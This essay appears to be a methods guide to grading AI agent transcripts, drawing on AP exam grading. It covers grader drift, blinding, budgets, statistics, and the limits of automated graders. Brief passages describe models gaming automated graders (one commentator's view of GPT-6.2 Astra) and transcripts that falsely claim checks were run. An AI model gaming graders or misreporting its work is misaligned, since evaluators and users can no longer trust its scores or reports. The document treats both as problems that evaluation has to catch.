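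Small drifts are hard to detect with either method. In the example, with 200 second readings from the first session and 200 answers regraded later, both in the 20-to-80 mix, the standard error of the estimated drift is about 0.027 points, so a real drift of 0.036 points could easily look like chance. A trend-scoring sample of this size can rule out a large shift, but it can't support a claim that one model beats another by a few hundredths of a point.

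### Comparing successive models

If the same graders are always 0.3 points too strict, every model they grade loses 0.3 points and the differences between models stay correct. But if their strictness drifts between grading one model in January and its successor in June, the difference between the two models will be wrong. Suppose the older model averages 2.4 and the newer one 2.6. If the graders became 0.2 points more lenient in the meantime, the models are equally good.

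Drift in grading does less harm to comparisons between AP students than to comparisons between AI models, because Readers grade a whole year's answers within a short period. A student graded on a lenient day gains a little, but if the papers are well mixed, one school's students shouldn't gain more than another's. In AI evaluation, the main result is often a comparison between an old model and a new one, and the older model is almost always graded first, so drift can be mistaken for a difference between the models.

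*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) describes how this nearly hid a real improvement at micro1, a company that uses an AI agent to interview job candidates by video. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches on nine qualities, such as latency and how the agent handled interruptions. One reviewer worked alone until late May, when a second joined and scored roughly half of each later batch.

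The second reviewer was stricter by 0.79 standard deviations. With half of the scores coming from that reviewer, the average should drop by about 0.4 standard deviations even if the agent stays the same, and the raw trend did flatten. After adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the period. Support tickets about interviews also fell by about 10 percent a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which is consistent with a real improvement.

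The adjustment was possible because the first reviewer had scored every batch and overlapped with the second in nine of them. But it depends on each reviewer's severity staying the same, which the paper only partly tests. If the first reviewer gradually became more lenient, her drift would account for some of the 0.53. She could check this by rescoring some of the March recordings in August, mixed with new ones and with all dates removed.

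Saved recordings help with another problem at the company. The agent's performance changed even between logged updates, perhaps because the supplier of the underlying model altered it without changing its name. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks, an old evaluation is too uninformative for the company to detect a change as large as the largest effect it has observed from an update, although this figure is very uncertain. A recording from March stays the same even if the agent interviews differently by August, so regrading it separates changes in the reviewers from changes in the agent.

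Automated graders don't get tired, but an evaluator who replaces one with a newer version may change the standard all at once. Donoghue and Sgammato note that the trap in trend scoring also applies when organizers compare two versions of a scoring program. The shift could be much larger than human drift. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 11 language models as essay graders. On one set of student essays, the models' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the gap between two trained human raters would suggest. On another set, scored from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient and the harshest models were 219 points apart on average, even though the models' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. An evaluator who chose a new grader for its correlation with human scores would have no warning of such a shift.

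The simplest protection against drift is to grade the old and new models' transcripts together, in random order and without labels showing which model produced them. Any drift then affects both models about equally, and the evaluator doesn't have to estimate it. Regrading 60 old transcripts at 20 minutes each takes one grader about 20 hours. Trend scoring requires less regrading per comparison when there are many old models or thousands of old transcripts, but it adds the uncertainty of the drift estimate to every comparison.

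### How points become grades

Even if readers applied a rubric the same way every year, the meaning of a grade of 3 could change, because the College Board decides how many points a student needs for each grade from 1 to 5. Since 2022, it has been changing how it makes that decision.

A small panel of college instructors used to judge what level of performance deserved each AP grade. The College Board now uses evidence-based standard setting (EBSS), which combines judgments from hundreds of instructors with data such as AP students' results in later college courses. For English Literature, the College Board's *Key EBSS Findings* lists nine professors in the 2022 panel and 570 in the 2025 process.

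Pass rates, the share of students with a 3 or higher, have risen sharply in several subjects. According to the College Board, the rate rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 74 percent in 2025 in English Language, and from 47 to 66 percent in Physics 1. The chairs of three University of California faculty committees wrote a letter about these increases in January 2026, and the university's Academic Council sent it to the campuses in February as *New College Board Scoring System for Advanced Placement (AP) Exams* (Palazoglu, 2026). The university uses AP grades for admission, credit and course placement, so if a 3 has become easier to earn, students could end up in courses they aren't ready for.

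The faculty accepted that the new method is, at face value, probably more robust than small panels. Their main complaint was that, even after sending the College Board 26 detailed questions, they still needed more concrete evidence for its claims that the new grades are valid, precise and fair. The only published paper the College Board had cited for the method was a mostly conceptual one from 2013. The faculty recommended that campuses compare pass rates since 2015 and reconsider their credit rules where necessary.

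The College Board answers that the old panels were erratic. One panel raised the pass rate in Spanish Language from 56 to 89 percent in one year. The College Board also argues that subjects with pass rates below 60 percent were out of line with the 60 to 80 percent typical of other AP subjects. The second argument is weak by itself, because different students take different subjects and there is no reason their pass rates should match. Evidence that students who score a 3 do well in the next college course would be much more convincing, and the faculty wanted to see this kind of evidence in more detail.

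The new method may not be responsible for every increase in the letter. The faculty say English Literature began using it in 2022, when the pass rate rose well above its earlier average of 57 percent. But according to the College Board's summary, the subject used a panel in 2022 and switched to the evidence-based method in 2025, when the rate rose only from 72 to 74 percent. If the summary is right, the large increase came from the old method.

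Statistics appears to have been unaffected through 2025. It wasn't among the nine subjects for which the College Board set new standards that year, the faculty letter doesn't mention it, and its pass rate fell slightly, from 62 to 60 percent. That may change with the new exam in May 2027. The College Board scheduled a new standard setting for Latin in 2026 because the course and exam were changing, and Statistics will probably need one for the same reason. If its pass rate then jumps, the cause could be the students, the new questions, the ten-point rubrics or the new grade boundaries, and the pass rate alone won't show which. AI evaluators create the same confusion when they change a benchmark's tasks, rubric and pass mark in one update. They can avoid it by scoring at least one older model under both versions.

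## Planning a grading session for AI transcripts

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare three models on data analysis tasks like the clinic example. Each model attempts the same 50 tasks four times, which gives 200 transcripts per model and 600 in all. Six graders and a lead score them from 0 to 4, and each reading takes 20 minutes. These illustrative numbers are enough to estimate how much grading time the session would take and the smallest difference between the models it could detect.

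### Hours and pay

| Work | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| First readings | 600 transcripts | 200 |
| Second readings by a different grader | 25 percent, or 150 transcripts | 50 |
| Hidden benchmarks | 20 for each of six graders | 40 |
| Training | 6 hours for each of six graders | 36 |
| Back-reading by the lead | 10 percent, or 60 transcripts | 20 |
| Total | | 346 |

At $30 an hour, which is what ETS pays AP Readers, the session costs $10,380, or about $17 per transcript. At $100 an hour, which is a guess at what a specialist such as a physician might charge, it costs $34,600, or about $58 per transcript. For oral exams at New York University, *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) puts the cost of human graders at $25 an hour.

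The reading time is just as uncertain. Annotators for *Inter-Agent Influence* needed 10 to 40 minutes per transcript, so the plan above would take 191 to 656 hours. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, using the judgments of ten researchers as the standard. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them in pairs, or 10 minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources for a considered opinion. An evaluator can get a better estimate by timing two graders on ten transcripts before setting the budget.

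The table leaves out some of the senior graders' work. Two people who independently score the 20 hidden benchmarks and 10 calibration transcripts need 20 hours. If graders agree on 80 percent of the double-graded transcripts, the lead needs another 10 hours to settle the 30 disagreements. A realistic total is closer to 376 hours.

Six hours of training also leaves room for only about 10 calibration transcripts, since 20 would take 6 hours and 40 minutes without any discussion. Many weak graders will pass a set that small, which is one reason to have so many hidden benchmarks. Each grader works about 54 hours in all, so the session should probably run for two weeks.

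### What the checks can detect

Training and checking take 146 of the 346 hours. The same money could pay for 438 more transcripts, which would shrink the margins of error on the models' averages by about a quarter at best. But then nobody would know how well the graders agreed, or whether one of them had misunderstood the rubric.

If the graders agree on 80 percent of the 150 double-graded transcripts, the 95 percent margin of error is

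1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 150) ≈ 0.064

or about 6 points either way, so the true rate is probably between 74 and 86 percent. For a single model, with 50 double-graded transcripts, the margin is 11 points. The session could easily miss that graders agree less about one model than about another. Double grading all 600 transcripts would cut the overall margin to about 3 points, but it would take 150 more hours.

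The more erratic a grader's scores are, the harder it is for benchmarks to detect that the grader is too severe or too lenient. Suppose a grader's scores vary randomly around the official ones with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The average difference over 20 benchmarks then has a standard error of 0.7/√20, or 0.16 points, and a 95% margin of error of about 0.3. The average will fall outside that margin about nine times in ten for a grader who is half a point too severe, but only about one time in ten for a grader who is a tenth of a point too severe, and one time in twenty for a perfectly calibrated grader.

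Reliably detecting the second grader's small difference in severity would take nearly 400 benchmarks, or about 130 hours of that grader's time. No evaluator will pay for this. A better solution is to assign the transcripts so that such a difference can't favor any model.

### Who grades which transcripts

An AP Statistics student's six free-response answers normally go to six different Readers. If Readers' severity varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, having one Reader grade all six answers would typically shift the student's average by about 0.3 points. With six Readers, and the investigative task counting for a quarter of the section, the typical shift falls to 0.13 points. Some students will still get harsher Readers than others, but each Reader affects only part of a student's score.

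A model has no such protection if one person grades all of its transcripts. Assigning two of six graders to each of three models would let them get to know their model, but the gap between two equally good models' scores would then have a standard deviation of 0.3 points from grader severity alone. Grading more transcripts wouldn't reduce the gap, because the same two people would still grade each model.

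The evaluator can avoid this by sorting the transcripts into 200 sets, each with one transcript from every model on the same task. Each grader gets 33 or 34 complete sets. A harsh grader then lowers all three models' scores by about the same amount, so the comparison stays fair. The four sets from any one task should go to four different graders. Graders should also read the three transcripts in a set at different times, because a mediocre report may look bad right after an excellent one.

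The evaluator randomly picks one set per task for a second reading, for a total of 150 transcripts. Six graders form 15 pairs, so each pair can share about 10 of these transcripts. The shared transcripts link the graders, so the evaluator can compare all six with a many-facet Rasch model.

Each grader should grade the transcripts in a separate random order. Sayyad and colleagues did this so that their raters wouldn't all be tired when they reached the same recordings.

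Ordinary code should do the randomizing, rather than a language model. Ipeirotis and Rizakos told an AI examiner to choose one of eight case studies at random for each student. It chose the same one, about Zillow's home-buying business, in 6 of the first 7 exams. After they removed that case, the examiner chose one about predictive policing in 14 of the next 22 exams, when random choice would have given about three. They then used code to draw the case, and no case came up in more than 8 of 37 exams.

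### Hiding where the work came from

Graders who know which model wrote a transcript may expect it to be good or bad. Model names can appear in the instructions, file paths or the agent's own introduction, so someone has to search for them and replace them with a neutral label. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, removed revealing file names from pairs of good and bad designs. They also found a position skew of 0.916, which meant a judge could do well by always choosing the same side. Randomizing the sides reduced the skew to about 0.5.

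Graders shouldn't see any earlier scores either, whether from a person or an automated grader. Sayyad and colleagues' raters never saw the automated scores and didn't know which recordings the researchers had damaged on purpose.

At the end of the session, the evaluator can ask graders to guess which model wrote each of 60 transcripts, to check whether they recognized the models by their style. With three models, random guessing should give about 20 right answers, and would give 28 or more only about 2 percent of the time. A high count means that blinding can't rule out bias, though it doesn't prove that graders were biased.

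Including some human work among the transcripts would show how the models compare with people, and whether fluent writing impresses graders too easily. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts reviewed AI research proposals and human papers without knowing which was which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success, so graders who relied on presentation would have overrated them.

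In this session, human analysts could do 20 of the 50 tasks. Grading their work would add only about 7 hours, but the analysts' time would cost much more. They would have to use the same tools as the AI and leave the same kind of log, or graders would recognize their work at once.

### Why 200 transcripts aren't 200 students

Two hundred transcripts from one model have much more in common than exams from 200 AP students. The students have different teachers, habits and gaps in their knowledge, although those in the same class may have learned the same mistake. Four attempts at one task are like one student taking the same exam four times. If the model doesn't check for missing data on the first attempt, it probably won't on the others.

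The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is here the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between tasks and not between attempts at the same task. With n transcripts and m attempts per task, the equivalent number of independent transcripts is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 200 transcripts give as much information as 200 / (1 + 3 × 0.5), or 80, independent ones. If every attempt at a task gets the same score, they give only as much as 50. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the margin of error for a model's average is 0.26 points when ρ is 0.5, compared with 0.17 if the transcripts were independent.

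The margin for the difference between two models would be 0.37 points if there were no overlap in which tasks are hard for them. But both models attempted the same tasks, so any difficulty they share cancels out when their averages are compared. If shared difficulty accounts for half of the variation between tasks, the margin falls to 0.29. The session is therefore probably large enough to distinguish a model that averages 2.4 from one that averages 2.0, but not from one that averages 2.3.

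Using 200 tasks once each would cut that margin to about 0.20 points with no extra grading, although someone would have to write 150 more tasks. Repeated attempts are worthwhile if the evaluator wants to know how consistent a model is, but new tasks are better for comparing averages.

The analysis has to account for the repeated attempts. One way is to draw 50 tasks at random with replacement, keep all the transcripts from each task drawn, recalculate the models' averages, and repeat thousands of times. The spread of the results gives the margin of error. In *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues similarly resampled whole prompts rather than individual comparisons. They also limited each proposal to 10 pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have been in 40 of 166.

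The 6-point margin on the agreement figure needs the same correction. It is slightly too small because, if a task is confusing, graders may disagree about all three of its double-graded transcripts.

Adding tasks makes the estimate for these three models more precise, but it can't show how a developer's next model will behave. The evaluator has a sample of only three models for predicting that, however many transcripts the graders read.

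### Where an automated grader fits

An automated grader could be the first reader, whose score stands unless somebody changes it. It could also check people's scores as a second reader, or only detect drift. It would save the most money as the first reader. Ipeirotis and Rizakos had three language models grade each oral exam and combined the grades in a fourth step, for $0.29 per exam in the first term and about $0.96 in the second. At those prices, grading 600 transcripts would cost $174 to $576, compared with $6,000 for human first readings at $30 an hour. Long agent logs would cost more to grade this way, but probably still much less than human grading.

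Whether a model's scores are good enough depends on what it has to judge. *Will It Teach as Intended?* (Riahi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots that 27 middle school teachers had set up for their classes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58 of the chatbots' replies to the teachers' test messages on four criteria, each on a scale of 1 to 4, and two researchers compared its scores with their own reading of the rubric. The researchers then revised the rubric and the model's instructions, and the model scored the same replies again.

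| Criterion | Weighted kappa, first round | Weighted kappa, after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the message | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fits the chatbot's purpose | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Follows the teacher's rules | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Keeps to the chosen personality and tone | 0.60 | 0.83 |

Exact matches on personality and tone, the weakest criterion, rose from 38 to 49 of the 58 replies, which accounts for 11 of the 14 additional matches across all four criteria. This suggests that the original wording was a large part of the problem. However, the researchers tested the new wording on the same replies they had used to write it, so it may do less well on others. They also read the model's scores and reasons during their review, which makes it easier to agree with those scores. To find out whether an automated grader can replace people, an evaluator should first have people score new transcripts without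 seeing the grader's scores.

*TASTE* shows how badly automated grading can do when the judgment is harder to put into rules. Baig and colleagues asked models to pick the better research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. In Sarah Wang's rerun, published in November 2026, newer models did no better, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so small differences between models mean little. But a model whose score can't be distinguished from guessing shouldn't be used as a first reader.

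The human standard in *TASTE* rests on a heavily selected set of comparisons. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another's preferences only 53 percent of the time. After discussion, they agreed 49 percent of the time overall and 68 percent of the time on the 65 of 353 comparisons in which the researcher felt strongly confident. Estimated agreement reached 77 percent after keeping only pairs with a gap of at least two points, including pairs that answered different prompts. So the models did poorly on pairs that people found relatively clear, and we don't know how anyone should score the rest.

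The models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the proposals. An automated grader can also fail to follow a rubric even when it is given the whole text. The rubric included an instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original prompt, but the models still did. On 18 pairs that shared a prompt, they became 17 points more accurate when the prompt was removed.

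Other biases could favor one of the models in the comparison. *DesignTaste* (2026) cites a 2023 analysis by Zheng and colleagues, which examined whether model judges favor answers because of their position, their length or the judge having written them. Models may also learn to score well with automated graders. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what such a grader will reward, even when the user wanted something else. That is one commentator's impression, but it is a good reason not to rely on an automated grader alone to score such a model.

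A second reader that is sometimes wrong can still be useful, as long as a person settles the disagreements. Say 30 of the 600 transcripts contain a false statement about a check, and the human graders catch 21 of them. An automated grader that also catches 70 percent would find about 6 of the other 9 if its mistakes are independent of theirs, but it may find none if the same confident wording misleads both.

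Planting errors can show which kinds of mistakes an automated grader misses. Sayyad and colleagues distorted eight recordings by clipping the sound. People lowered the audio clarity score on all eight, but the automated grader lowered it on none, although it lowered the natural speech score on four. The evaluator should therefore check that each kind of error lowers the score on the rubric item meant to catch it.

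Before comparing scores, the evaluator also has to allow for the automated grader's severity. In the first term of the oral exams, Gemini gave the 36 students an average of 16.3 points out of 20, and Claude gave them 13.0. The 3.3-point difference is about two thirds of a point on each of the exam's five 0-to-4 scales, so Gemini would have failed the benchmark test for human graders if Claude's scores had been the official ones.

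Each model then read the others' scores and reasons and could change its own. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.52 to 0.86, and the share of scores on which all three agreed rose from 29 to 74 percent. Gemini was still about one point more lenient than Claude. The models could agree more without their scores becoming more accurate. The course instructor had also graded all 36 exams and was about as lenient as Gemini, but accepted most of the stricter scores after reading the evidence for them. The stricter models may have been right or merely persuasive. Ipeirotis and Rizakos call this comparison informal and recommend that experts regrade a random sample without seeing the models' scores.

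Under one rule, an exam goes to a person if Claude's and GPT-5's scores differ by more than one point out of 20, or if Gemini's score is more than two points from the midpoint of those two. In the second term, this rule selected 1 of 37 exams. It saves a great deal of human work, but it can't find mistakes that all three models make. Applying it after the models have discussed their scores also hides some of the original disagreement.

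In this session, the automated grader is best used as an additional second reader for all 600 transcripts. It scores each one separately, and the lead reviews every transcript where its score differs from the human grader's by two points or more, after correcting for the average gap. If 5 percent of transcripts differ by that much, the lead needs 10 hours to review them. The 150 human second readings are still necessary, because agreement between a person and a program doesn't show how well two people agree. An automated grader could take over the first reading of factual items, such as whether the report gives the number of missing times, once its scores have matched those of human graders on new examples of those items.

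The same scores can reveal drift without extra work. If human graders average 0.1 points below the automated grader in the first week and 0.4 points below it in the second, they have probably become stricter, since the transcripts come in random order. With 300 transcripts a week, a change this large in the group's average is unlikely to be due to chance, although each grader's data are much noisier.

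This works only if the automated grader stays the same. When Sayyad and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the new model ranked the calls about as well, but its average score for audio clarity was 1.52 points below the human average on a five-point scale. The evaluator should use one version of the model throughout and have it rescore the 20 benchmarks every day in case the provider changes the model without notice.

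### When to stop

The lead should decide before the session which results will pause grading, because stopping is harder to justify once the money is spent. It may be enough to stop one grader. A reasonable limit is a difference of half a point from the official scores after ten benchmarks. An accurate grader would reach that limit about 2 percent of the time, but with six accurate graders, the chance that at least one reaches it is about 13 percent. The lead should therefore read some of the transcripts scored by a grader who reaches the limit before deciding that there is a problem. Regrading 50 transcripts takes about 17 hours, so the budget needs a reserve.

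Reading time is another sign. A grader who drops from 20 minutes per transcript to 7 may have become more efficient or may have stopped opening the tool results. The grading software can record which parts of a transcript each grader opens, and the lead can check these records on the first day.

Other signs should stop everyone:

- Two or more graders miss the same serious error in a benchmark. The rubric or the training is probably at fault, and more coaching for one person won't fix it.
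- Graders agree on 26 or fewer of the first 40 double-graded transcripts. If the true rate were 80 percent, this would happen only about 2 percent of the time.
- One rubric item, or one model, accounts for most of the disagreements. The graders have probably found a case that the rubric doesn't cover.
- The lead changes a rule that could affect earlier scores. Grading should continue only when there is a list of the transcripts to regrade.
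- A model name, or a score from the automated grader, becomes visible to the graders. The affected transcripts need new readers.
- The automated grader's scores on the benchmarks change overnight. Human grading can continue, but nobody should use the automated scores until the cause is clear.

If graders miss the false statements that the evaluator planted in the benchmarks, high agreement among them is no reason to continue, because they are probably all reading only the final reports.
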